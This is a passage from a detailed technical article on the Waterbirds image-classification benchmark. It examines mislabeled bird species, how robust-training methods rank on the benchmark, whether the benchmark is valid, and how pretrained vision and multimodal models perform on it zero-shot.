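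The comparisons within their table are more reliable because all three models used the same data. MaskTune's lead of 5.6 points over ERM is larger than the roughly 4.2 points that test noise could produce with 597 images. Group DRO's lead of 2.9 points over MaskTune could be noise, which supports their description of the two as similar.

### A harder test that looked easier

Jo and colleagues came across the label error while studying what happens when the few training images of a minority group don't represent that group well, as is likely with 56 images. Group DRO assumes that the distribution of images within each group is the same in training and testing.

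Their method, which they call hierarchical DRO, drops that assumption. Let $z(x)$ be the network's internal representation of image $x$, the list of numbers that goes into the last layer. The method trains on the most damaging representation within a small distance $\epsilon_g$ of the real one:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\beta}\;\sum_g \beta_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\epsilon_g}\ell(\theta;(z',y))\Big],\qquad \epsilon_g=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

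The group weights $\beta_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. With $\epsilon=0$, this is ordinary group DRO. Images in smaller groups are allowed to vary more, so the distance for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. For small distances, the inner maximum is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the representation.

To choose $\epsilon$, Jo and colleagues ordered the images in each group by similarity and held out the two ends in turn. Among the waterbirds on land, long beaks were more common at one end and short beaks at the other. The researchers then chose the $\epsilon$ that gave the highest accuracy for the minority group on the held-out images.

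To test the method, they built a "shifted" version of Waterbirds. In the training set, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl: gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers and Pacific loons. In the test set, the waterbirds on land are all seabirds, such as gulls, terns and albatrosses. They count guillemots as seabirds, unlike Sagawa and colleagues. The restriction applies only to waterbirds on land, so a network can still learn what a gull looks like from training images with water, but it has to recognize the gull in a forest without having seen any seabird there.

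This should be harder than the original test. For two of the five methods, though, the scores went up:

| Method | Original | Shifted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 79.1 ± 1.8 | −10.1 |
| PDE | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 84.4 ± 4.6 | −5.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting, training data only | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | +1.1 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | +2.9 |

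All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. LISA blends pairs of training images that share a class or a background. PDE (progressive data expansion) starts training on a small set with balanced groups and gradually adds the other images.

The two versions differ in their labels as well as their birds. Jo and colleagues corrected the three mislabeled species while building the shifted version, but the original scores still used the released labels. About 45 mislabeled landbirds lower scores on the original test group, while the shifted group contains only seabirds. Group DRO and hierarchical DRO scored higher on the shifted group because the clean labels raised their scores more than the unfamiliar birds lowered them.

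Jo and colleagues checked this by correcting the labels of the original version and training both methods on it:

| Method | Released labels, no shift | Corrected labels, no shift | Corrected labels, shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 0.3 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |

With corrected labels in both versions, the shifted test is harder, as expected. The shift lowers group DRO's score by 2.4 points and hierarchical DRO's by 1.4. Both drops are smaller than the difference of about 3 points that test noise alone could produce between two independent scores at this level. A similar shift in the CelebA face photos, where the blond men wear glasses only in the test set, lowers group DRO's score by 29.5 points and hierarchical DRO's by 18.3.

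The drops for LISA and PDE are harder to interpret. Their original scores also come from the released labels, so if correction would have raised them by about 4 points, the shift itself lowered LISA's score by about 14 points and PDE's by about 10. But Jo and colleagues ran the shifted experiments themselves and took most of the original scores for existing methods from earlier papers, so some of the drop could come from less successful training. They didn't run either method on corrected data without the shift, which would have isolated its effect. PDE's score also varied a lot between runs.

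### How much do the labels alone matter?

Hierarchical DRO's score rose by 4.3 points, from 90.8% to 95.1%, when the errors were corrected. This is the most useful figure in these experiments because Jo and colleagues, who developed the method, produced both scores, and the gain is larger than the 2.8 points that test noise could explain. Group DRO's gain of 3.5 points is less certain because its score on the released labels comes from an earlier paper.

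The gain is about as large as expected from the number of mislabeled test images. At 90.8%, hierarchical DRO correctly classified about 583 of the 642 images labeled as waterbirds on land in the released test set. At 95.1%, it correctly classified about 568 of the 597 true waterbirds on land. If the model was otherwise equally good and waterbirds on land were the worst group both times, the 15 additional answers counted as correct under the released labels were landbirds that it had called waterbirds, matching about a third of the 45 wrong labels. The same calculation for group DRO gives about 20, or a little under half. These estimates are rough, but they are consistent with the idea that networks partly learn the mistaken labels for the three species.

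With corrected labels, average accuracy rose by 2.0 points for group DRO and 3.7 for hierarchical DRO. Correcting the test labels can't explain the whole gain, because the wrong ones lowered even a perfect bird expert's average accuracy by only 1.6 points. The models must have changed too. They trained on different labels, and Jo and colleagues chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so correcting the validation labels may also have led them to different settings.

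Differences in training can easily hide an effect of 4 points. The MaskTune team got 89.3% with group DRO on its corrected data, 4.8 points less than Jo and colleagues got after correcting only the labels. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), which introduced PDE, group DRO scored 86.7% on the released dataset with a learning rate of 0.00001 and an L2 penalty of 1, but 77.3% when both were 0.01. The lower score came with a higher average accuracy, 97.1% instead of 93.2%.

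Correct labels appear to raise the scores of strong robust methods by roughly 4 points, although this evidence comes from one team and only two methods. No comparable measurement exists for ERM. If ERM's worst group is waterbirds on land, better grading could add at most 4 to 6 points to its usually reported scores. The effect of retraining it on clean labels is unknown. Neither team separately measured the effect of removing extra birds.

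### Does the order of methods change?

Correcting the labels could separate models that tie on the released ones, because the correction doesn't affect all models equally. For example, two models could each score 93.0% on the images labeled as waterbirds on land, with 597 right answers and 45 errors. The first recognizes every bird's true type, so its errors are the 45 mislabeled landbirds. The second has learned to label those landbirds as waterbirds, and its errors are on 45 real waterbirds. On the corrected labels, the first model scores 100% and the second scores 552/597, or 92.5%, though retraining would give the second a chance to catch up.

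The published reruns show no such reversal. On the corrected MaskTune data, ERM still trails group DRO by 8.5 points, which is between the gaps that *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* and Alavi report for the released data. Hierarchical DRO led group DRO by 0.2 points before the correction and by 1.0 point after it, both within the noise.

Alavi's experiments cover more methods, but change more than the labels. For a variant called Waterbirds-2S, Alavi built new composites with the corrected species list and added a faint watermark that matches the label 90% of the time, so that the network has two shortcuts to avoid. The worst-group accuracies were:

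| Method | Standard Waterbirds | Waterbirds-2S |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 ± 1.4 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6 ± 0.8 | 83.1 ± 3.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 ± 1.4 | 85.6 ± 1.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 89.6 ± 0.6 |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns. Their scores can't be compared between columns, because the watermark makes the task harder and Alavi groups the new variant's images by which cues are misleading, without separating the two types of bird. The methods are also at least 5.7 points apart on the standard dataset, so a correction that changes scores by about 4 points would be unlikely to reorder them. It could more easily reorder LISA, PDE, group DRO and deep feature reweighting in Jo and colleagues' results for the released labels, where the best and worst of these four are only 1.4 points apart.

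## Does Waterbirds rank training methods in a meaningful way?

Waterbirds separates strong training methods from weak ones fairly well, but it is a poor guide to which strong method is best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024), the most detailed study of the question, found Waterbirds to be among the most valid datasets of its kind. However, that finding is probably based partly on its agreement with a second dataset made from the same birds.

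### Do other datasets give the same ranking?

Bell and colleagues started from scores that Yang and colleagues had published for a range of methods and datasets. Deep feature reweighting had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.0%) but the second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%), a collection of photos of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light. Across the 19 methods in the published tables, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.15, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship.

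Most of the problem seems to lie with NICO++ rather than Waterbirds. NICO++ has at most 50 test images per group, so a score of 38%, the average on that dataset, has a standard error of at least 6.9 points. The standard deviation between methods is only 5.8 points, so chance could produce much of the NICO++ ranking. With only 19 methods, the correlation is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.33, and leaving out deep feature reweighting changes the estimate to +0.18.

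NICO++ also poses a different problem because some of its combinations of object and context never appear in training, so reweighting the groups can't help with them. Even the reversal for deep feature reweighting depends on the setup, because the method came first on both datasets when Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels.

CelebA is a better comparison, since it has a strong spurious correlation and shares no images with Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues call its agreement with Waterbirds mild, and the published scores on the two datasets have a correlation of about 0.38. Again, one method greatly affects the result. MMD, which trains a network to represent different groups similarly, scored 83.9% on Waterbirds but 24.4% on CelebA. Without MMD, the correlation is about 0.70.

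### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that datasets should agree only if they test similar things. They set out three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** an ordinarily trained model should do much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
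- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they introduce a statistic, $K$, for how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. They train one model with ERM and another with a reweighted loss, in which each image's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86, and a landbird on land gets 1.4. $K$ compares the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

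$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of the worst group, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ are the reweighted and ordinary models. A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32. If this is a natural logarithm averaged over images, as its size suggests, the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 ($e^{1.32}$) times the probability that the ordinary model does.

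Measuring only how often birds and backgrounds match would miss part of this difficulty, because a network can't use a background it can't recognize. When the researchers altered Waterbirds, $K$ fell with noise added to the backgrounds and rose with noise added to the birds. Computing $K$ with group DRO instead of the reweighted model gave almost the same values across datasets, with a correlation of 0.97.

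To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues first calculate the correlation between the methods' scores for each pair of datasets. They then fit a line relating this correlation to the difference in $K$ between the two datasets, and report the slope with its sign reversed. A value of 0.41 means the expected correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

These are the results for ten of their datasets:

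| Dataset | Task | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on land or water | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Birds in urban or rural scenes | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Hair color | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
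| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and Citybirds tie for the highest convergent validity. ERM also clearly fails on Waterbirds, where it had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the 19 methods. Many robustness benchmarks apparently don't show this failure. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that ERM often has the highest accuracy on popular tests of generalization to new conditions, and attributes this to test sets without a harmful change in the spurious correlation.

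The first two requirements are easy to meet, though. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants to have no usable spurious correlation, and it met both, because some groups are harder than others and methods get somewhat different scores on any dataset. The case for Waterbirds therefore depends mostly on convergent validity.

### Citybirds has the same birds

Bell and colleagues made Citybirds to check their approach. They ran the Waterbirds scripts with different backgrounds from Places, using streets and downtowns for the urban scenes and farms and cultivated fields for the rural ones. They matched the number of images in each group to that in Waterbirds and expected the two datasets to be equally valid.

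They describe no change to the birds, so Citybirds almost certainly has the same "tern" labels and the same soft-edged cut-outs. If a method learns to call an eastern towhee a waterbird, its score can rise on both datasets. The same goes for a method that responds to a rim of pond water around a duck. Such shared errors would make the two datasets agree more, and the agreement would look like evidence that both are valid. (Citybirds could expose one flaw, the extra waterbirds in water scenes, because streets and fields should contain fewer of them.)

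Scores on other benchmarks can also agree because of shared design. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares tests of demographic bias in language models. Scores from the same test for different groups of people had a correlation about 0.7 higher than scores from different tests for the same group.

The line fitted for Waterbirds apparently includes Citybirds. The difference in $K$ between the two datasets is zero, so high agreement between them makes the slope steeper. If the shared birds raised the correlation between the two datasets by 0.4, they would add between 0.10 and 0.18 to the slope, depending on which other datasets are in the fit. That is a quarter to almost half of the reported 0.41. Waterbirds might still do reasonably well without Citybirds, but Bell and colleagues don't report the slope for that case.

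CheXpert would be a more independent check, because it contains X-rays instead of birds and its $K$ of 1.35 is close to that of Waterbirds. In the scores Yang and colleagues obtained without group labels, the correlation between the two datasets across 17 methods is only about 0.13. This is weak evidence against Waterbirds, because Bell and colleagues gave their methods the group labels, which changes the behavior of many of them.

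### Is there enough room between the scores?

The methods' scores have a standard deviation of 5.31 points, which is larger than the test noise of about 1.6 points (the standard error for scores around 80%). If a method's accuracy also varies by 3 points between training runs, averaging three runs reduces that variation to about 1.7 points. Together, these two sources of noise would account for less than a fifth of the variance between methods, so most of the spread would reflect real differences between the methods.

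The 19 published scores lead to a similar conclusion. In about 60% of the 171 possible pairs, the two scores differ by more than the 4.4 points that test noise could explain. Waterbirds can therefore usually distinguish a method near the top from one near the bottom.

However, this calculation ignores luck in the search for training settings. Bell and colleagues used the same software as Yang and colleagues and searched just as widely, but some of their scores were very different:

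| Method | Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues | Waterbirds, Bell and colleagues | Citybirds, Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 88.7 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 84.8 | 89.5 |

All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. Reweighting gives images from small groups more weight, while resampling draws them more often.

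Resampling gained almost 8 points in the rerun and group DRO about 6, each more than the standard deviation between methods. Deep feature reweighting, which had led with 91.0%, lost at least 4 points, since the best score in the rerun was LISA's 87.0%. Yang and colleagues selected models by test-set accuracy for these figures, while Bell and colleagues used the validation set. Selecting on the test set should raise scores, so this difference can't explain why group DRO and resampling did better in the rerun.

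In the rerun, only 2.2 points separate the four methods on Waterbirds, and their order is different on Citybirds, which shows the same birds in front of streets and farms. The same method scores higher on both datasets in just three of the six possible pairs, as many as expected on average from random rankings. LISA scored highest on Waterbirds but lower than group DRO on Citybirds.

Comparisons assembled from different papers are even less reliable. A table in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists worst-group accuracies of 86.7% for Just Train Twice and 86.0% for group DRO. Under the common procedure of Yang and colleagues, group DRO was clearly ahead, with 78.6% against 72.0% for Just Train Twice. The 2024 table also pairs group DRO's 86.0% with an average accuracy of 97.4%, but those figures match two different training regimes in the 2019 paper. The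 model there with 86.0% on its worst group averaged 93.2%.

Large differences between methods are more consistent than small ones when the network or pretraining changes. Yang and colleagues tested ERM, Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting with 11 combinations of network type and pretraining. With group labels available, deep feature reweighting had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all 11. Just Train Twice beat ERM in six, lost in four and tied in one.

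The top scores are also close together. *Spawrious*, which introduces newer image tests, lists over-saturation among the problems of earlier datasets for spurious correlations. The "tern" labels in Waterbirds bring the top scores even closer together.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Deep feature reweighting led on worst-group accuracy in the 2023 scores, but MMD had the highest plain test average, at 93.0% against 92.3%. MMD also had higher precision (the share of a model's answers for a class that are correct), with 83.1% on its worse class compared with 77.5% for deep feature reweighting. Someone who wanted few false reports of waterbirds might reasonably prefer MMD.

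### Does a good rank carry over to new data?

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. They tested this approach on eight datasets, comparing it with choosing the method that had the best average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones, and count it as successful on five.

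One of the five is a tie, on NICO++, and another uses Citybirds to choose a method for Waterbirds. In the other three, the advantage over the better of the two alternatives was 0.1 to 0.4 points. On MetaShift, the suggested method scored 7.7 points lower than the one with the best average over valid benchmarks. Waterbirds was the closest benchmark twice, for Colored MNIST and Citybirds. The best method on Waterbirds, LISA, was also the best on Colored MNIST, but it scored 0.9 points lower than group DRO on Citybirds.

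A new dataset may also contain several misleading features, whereas Waterbirds deliberately includes only one, as *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out. Reducing a model's reliance on one misleading feature can increase errors caused by another. Alavi shows how this can happen in an idealized linear classifier.

Suppose the bird contributes 2 units of evidence for the right answer, and the background contributes 2.5 and a watermark 1.5, each either for or against it. If the background is misleading but the watermark is not, the total is $2-2.5+1.5=1$, and the classifier is right. A method that removes only the watermark's influence leaves $2-2.5=-0.5$, and the classifier is now wrong. In the group where both features mislead, the total rises from −2 to −0.5. In this model, the method can lower accuracy on other groups without lowering worst-group accuracy, which can't fall.

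## What does Waterbirds measure in large pretrained models?

Researchers usually test large pretrained models on Waterbirds without training them on the dataset. In this zero-shot setting, the model receives a test image and the two class names, and classifies the image using what it learned earlier, mostly from captioned images on the web. It can't have learned a shortcut from the 95% split, so a gap in accuracy between groups must have another cause. The model may have learned from ordinary photos that gulls go with the sea, or it may classify cut-and-paste images poorly. The meaning it learned for "waterbird" may also differ from the one Sagawa and colleagues intended.

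Some shortcuts in a training set do not appear in pretrained models. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* that CLIP was no less accurate on the blond men in CelebA, a group on which ERM models do badly. Waterbirds is different because its correlation also holds outside the dataset, where most photos of ducks show water.

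### Matching images to words

CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify an image $x$, researchers embed a sentence such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class $y$ and choose the class whose text embedding $t_y$ points in the most similar direction to the image embedding $g(x)$:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;\cos\big(g(x),\,t_y\big).$$

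Yang, Nushi and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP this way:

| Image network | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4 | 44.9 | 59.0 | 91.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 99.3 | 90.2 | 34.0 | 55.6 |

The ResNet-50's predictions depend on the background about as much as on the bird. The ViT, a much larger network, has a lower worst-group accuracy, but the background affects it less. Changing the scene from land to water makes the ViT 9 percentage points more likely to call a landbird a waterbird, compared with 49 points for the ResNet-50. The ViT's main problem is that it answers "landbird" too often, including for 44% of the waterbirds on water.

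A different cutoff between the two answers would fix much of this. If the difference between the two similarities follows a bell curve of the same width in every group, the best cutoff would raise the ViT's worst-group accuracy from 34% to about 67%, without changing how the model represents birds or backgrounds. The ResNet-50 would improve only from 45% to about 52%. Low scores on the same test can therefore have different causes.

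The fine-tuning results support this reading. The researchers retrained only the final layers of both networks, which map images and text into the shared space, using CLIP's usual loss on the Waterbirds training set. They used the validation groups to decide when to stop. The ViT's worst-group accuracy rose from 34.0% to 89.7%, even though the training set has the spurious correlation, so the layers they left unchanged must already have contained most of the information needed to tell the birds apart. Fine-tuning with ERM instead gave only 58.1%, so the training objective mattered too.

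The choice of average matters even more in zero-shot tests. Weighting accuracy by the training set's group proportions puts the ResNet-50 ahead of the ViT, 90.8% to 88.5%. A plain average over the test images would put it 13 points behind, 70.5% to 83.7%. The training set's proportions have no special relevance to a model that never trained on it, so the plain average seems better here.

### Asking multimodal models a question

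Multimodal language models can take an image and a written question, which makes it possible to explain the classes. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues first listed the seabirds and waterfowl that Sagawa and colleagues count as waterbirds. They then asked, "Is there a waterbird in the image?" and told the model to answer yes or no. They tested three open models with between 7 and 11 billion parameters:

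| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.0 | 64.0 | 81.4 | 94.6 |
| LLaVA | 99.8 | 77.4 | 13.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama | 70.9 | 39.0 | 79.9 | 94.3 |

(All the published accuracies fit groups of exactly 831 images, which is the number of waterbirds on land in the whole dataset. The researchers apparently drew equal groups from all three splits, which is reasonable when nobody trains on any of them.)

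All three models are more accurate when the background matches the bird. Their worst-group accuracies, which range from 13.2% to 64.0%, are a poor measure of how much the background matters. A water background raises the share of "yes" (waterbird) answers by almost the same amount for Qwen and Llama: 13 and 14 points for waterbirds, and 32 points each for landbirds. Llama's worst-group accuracy is 25 points lower because it also answers "yes" for 29% of landbirds on forest backgrounds. LLaVA errs in the opposite direction, answering "no" for most waterbirds on land.

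The wording of the question also matters. The question is whether the image contains a waterbird, not what kind of bird is in the foreground, so "yes" is correct when the scene behind a landbird already has gulls in it. But such scenes would have to be very common to explain Qwen's 36% error rate on landbirds on water.

The main text of *SpurLens* groups Waterbirds with CelebA among older benchmarks that "fail to challenge" multimodal models in a zero-shot setting. This fits the CelebA results, in which one Qwen model classified more than 96% of the blond men correctly. But it conflicts with the paper's appendix, which describes significant gaps in the Waterbirds results and treats them as a sign of spurious correlations.

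### Do unnatural images explain the gaps?

The same appendix warns that multimodal models may err because the composites are artificial and unlike their training images. Artificiality alone doesn't seem to explain the errors, since every image is a composite and Qwen still gets about 95% in both majority groups. But a duck standing in a bamboo forest looks stranger than a duck on a lake, and the test can't separate the effect of an unusual combination from the influence of the background.

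Ordinary photos avoid the pasting problem. For each kind of object, Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest things that often appear with it, then compared models' accuracy on photos with and without them. On photos from the COCO collection, GPT-4o-mini recognized objects 88.0% of the time with the most influential cue present and 67.6% without it. Choosing the most influential of up to 32 cues exaggerates this 20.4-point gap, but the same kind of selection among random rankings produced a gap of only 10.6 points. Multimodal models therefore depend on surroundings in real photos, so it would be surprising if none of the Waterbirds gap came from the background.

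*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* is a less direct check that also uses real photos. After correcting a model's answers about 500 birds, the researchers tested it on other photos of the same species, with and without the background. The results show that backgrounds can mislead a model, but blanking them out can also cause errors. Without the background, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 92.4% for one editing method and from 85.2% to 87.8% for another, but fell from 93.4% to 89.0% for the researchers' own method.

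### Telling the model to ignore the background

Roder and Schweighofer tested three pretrained models in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, published in June 2026. They asked Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a multimodal model that reasons before it answers, whether each picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species, and told it to "Ignore the background for your answer." They used CLIP to compare each image with the class names. SAM3 outlines whatever object a user names, so they chose the class name that produced the larger outline.

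| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Plain test average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| SAM3 | 38.0 | 64.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG-14 | 31.5 | 60.0 |

Qwen3-VL's performance dropped significantly without the instruction. Its 70.6% therefore reflects how well the model can ignore the background when told to, more than what it does by default. Someone using such a model to sort wildlife photos may not think to include the instruction.

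The prompt doesn't define "waterbird", while the *SpurLens* prompt defines it but doesn't mention the background. The two Qwen scores, 64.0% and 70.6%, come from different models given different prompts, so the difference between them is not a clean measure of progress.

The researchers ran the same three models on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in various settings. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%, depending on the version of the test, compared with 31.5% on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL's was between 72.8% and 85.7%, so the two datasets are much closer in difficulty for that model. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in pretraining data and that these tasks lack a strong link between breed and background. Vocabulary may also matter, because people often write "corgi" or "labrador" in captions but seldom write "landbird" under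 a photo of a sparrow. Researchers could check this by having CLIP choose among the 200 species names and then sorting its answers into the two classes.

Their own method does train on Waterbirds. One person spent just over four hours marking the birds in 287 images on a coarse grid. A small network learned from these marks to find the birds in the rest of the training set. The program then cuts out each bird, fills the hole with generated scenery, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds to make new training images. A ResNet-50 trained on these images reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy even without the 240 minority images. The next best method scored 79.1%, although it used the exact bird masks.

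The ResNet-50 learned from thousands of labeled examples what this dataset counts as a waterbird, including the species with wrong labels, while Qwen3-VL was given only the two words. Their results therefore don't show that the ResNet-50 recognizes birds better.

### Taking the background out of the representation

Zaazou and Thomas, in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, retrained the image networks themselves. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of an embedding for the object and one for the background, and their method relies on this. On 300,000 composite images, the cosine similarity between the scene's embedding and this sum averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

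In the first step, they paste one bird onto $K=10$ random scenes $x_1,\dots,x_K$ and average the embeddings from a frozen copy $f^*$ of the network:

$$a=\frac{\sum_k f^*(x_k)}{\big\lVert\sum_k f^*(x_k)\big\rVert}.$$

The bird is the same every time and the scenes differ, so the average keeps the bird's contribution while the differences between scenes largely cancel. In the second step, they paste the bird onto further scenes $\hat x_m$ and train the network $f$ to produce the same embedding $a$ each time, by minimizing

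$$1-\cos\big(f(\hat x_m),\,a\big).$$

They then tested the network in two ways. One was the usual zero-shot test. The other was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's embeddings of the Waterbirds training images. They trained one probe with the normal 95% match between birds and backgrounds and another with a 100% match, which leaves no minority images. These are the worst-group accuracies:

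| Model | Zero-shot | Probe, 95% match | Probe, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 51.3 | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| CLIP, retrained | 72.1 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| SigLIP 2, original | 50.9 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| SigLIP 2, retrained | 59.1 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

Some of the gain comes from training on birds against many backgrounds. A control version of CLIP trained on the same composites, but with ordinary class labels, reached 82.7% with the 95% match and 71.4% with the 100% match.

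The difference between the zero-shot and probe columns says a good deal about what the zero-shot test measures. Zaazou and Thomas also measured how far a change of background moves the average embedding of a type of bird, relative to the normal spread. This fell from 30.4 to 2.2 for CLIP and from 36.8 to 2.5 for SigLIP 2, so the retrained networks hardly respond to the background. A probe on the retrained embeddings scores above 90%, yet the zero-shot scores are only 72.1% and 59.1%. Most of the remaining zero-shot errors probably come from the match between the embeddings and the words "landbird" and "waterbird". (The retraining may have made that match worse, since it changed the image network and not the text network.)

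### Have the models seen the test birds?

Zaazou and Thomas used CUB birds for retraining, so they had to avoid training on test images. They compared the CUB file names with the official Waterbirds list and removed every photo in its validation or test set. Each CUB photo appears exactly once in Waterbirds, so this left the 4,795 training birds.

This filter can't remove images from CLIP's earlier training. Their version of CLIP had already been trained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned images from the web, which is also where CUB's photos come from. Caltech's warning on the CUB page covers this case because it applies to networks pretrained on any images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, as well as on ImageNet.

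The known overlap between ImageNet and CUB is small. The blog post *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB* describes a search for identical files that found 23 pairs. An earlier list by the developer of another image network had 22 matches among CUB's 5,794 test photos. That is 0.4% of the test set, or two or three of the 642 waterbirds on land if the matches are spread evenly. Even if the model got all of these right only because it had trained on them, its worst-group accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point. But the search misses resized or re-saved copies, so the true overlap could be larger.

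The overlap with web-scale collections may be much larger, and captions that name the species would make the overlapping photos more useful to a model. This overlap would more likely hide a gap between groups, by helping a model recognize a particular mallard even in a forest. It wouldn't create a gap, because the script assigned backgrounds at random within each type of bird. The finished composites have also been online for years, so newer models may have trained on some of them.

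### What the wrong labels cost a zero-shot model

The three mislabeled species lower a zero-shot model's score because the model never sees the training labels. The definition in the *SpurLens* prompt makes this worse because it lists terns but not towhees or meadowlarks. A model that follows the instructions exactly is marked wrong on those birds.

The cost depends on which group is worst. If a model calls a share $a$ of the real waterbirds on land "waterbird", and does the same for a share $f$ of the landbirds on land, its accuracy on the released labels is about

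$$0.93\,a+0.07\,f,$$

because about 7% of the birds in that group are really landbirds. Qwen scored 81.4% in this group and called only 4% of landbirds on land waterbirds, so its accuracy on the real waterbirds was probably about 87%. But its worst group was landbirds on water, which has none of the mislabeled birds, so its worst-group accuracy would stay at about 64%. LLaVA's worst group was waterbirds on land, and correcting the labels would raise its score by only about one point, to 14%. The penalty is larger for more accurate models.

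Accounting for the wrong labels without rerunning the model could raise Qwen3-VL's worst-group accuracy from 70.6% to at most 75.9%, and only if its worst group was one of the two waterbird groups. The wrong labels therefore don't explain most of its errors.

### Does the dataset still challenge new models?

The newest published zero-shot score appears to be the June 2026 result for Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model. There don't seem to be any published Waterbirds scores for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the dataset still challenges them. Results from small open models and CLIP are weak evidence about much stronger systems.

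A fair test of a new model would use corrected labels, define the classes in the prompt, and report results for each of the four groups with and without an instruction to ignore the background.

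## How have researchers rebuilt the dataset?

The photos, masks and scenes behind Waterbirds are public, so researchers can recombine them. For Waterbirds-2S, Alavi corrected the labels, added a watermark as a second misleading cue, and put every test bird in every group. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) introduced Waterbirds-Seg, which has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and tests whether a network can outline the bird as well as name it. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) paired each image with one of the same bird on the opposite kind of background.

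| Flaw | Waterbirds-2S | Waterbirds-Seg | Matched swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "tern" labels | Fixed | Remain | Probably remain |
| Different birds in each test group | Fixed | Remain | Fixed within each pair |
| Fewer waterbirds than landbirds | Remains | Fixed | Remains |
| Traces of cutting and pasting | Remain | Remain | Remain, but both twins have the same cut-out |
| Extra birds in the scenes | Probably remain | Probably remain | Probably remain |

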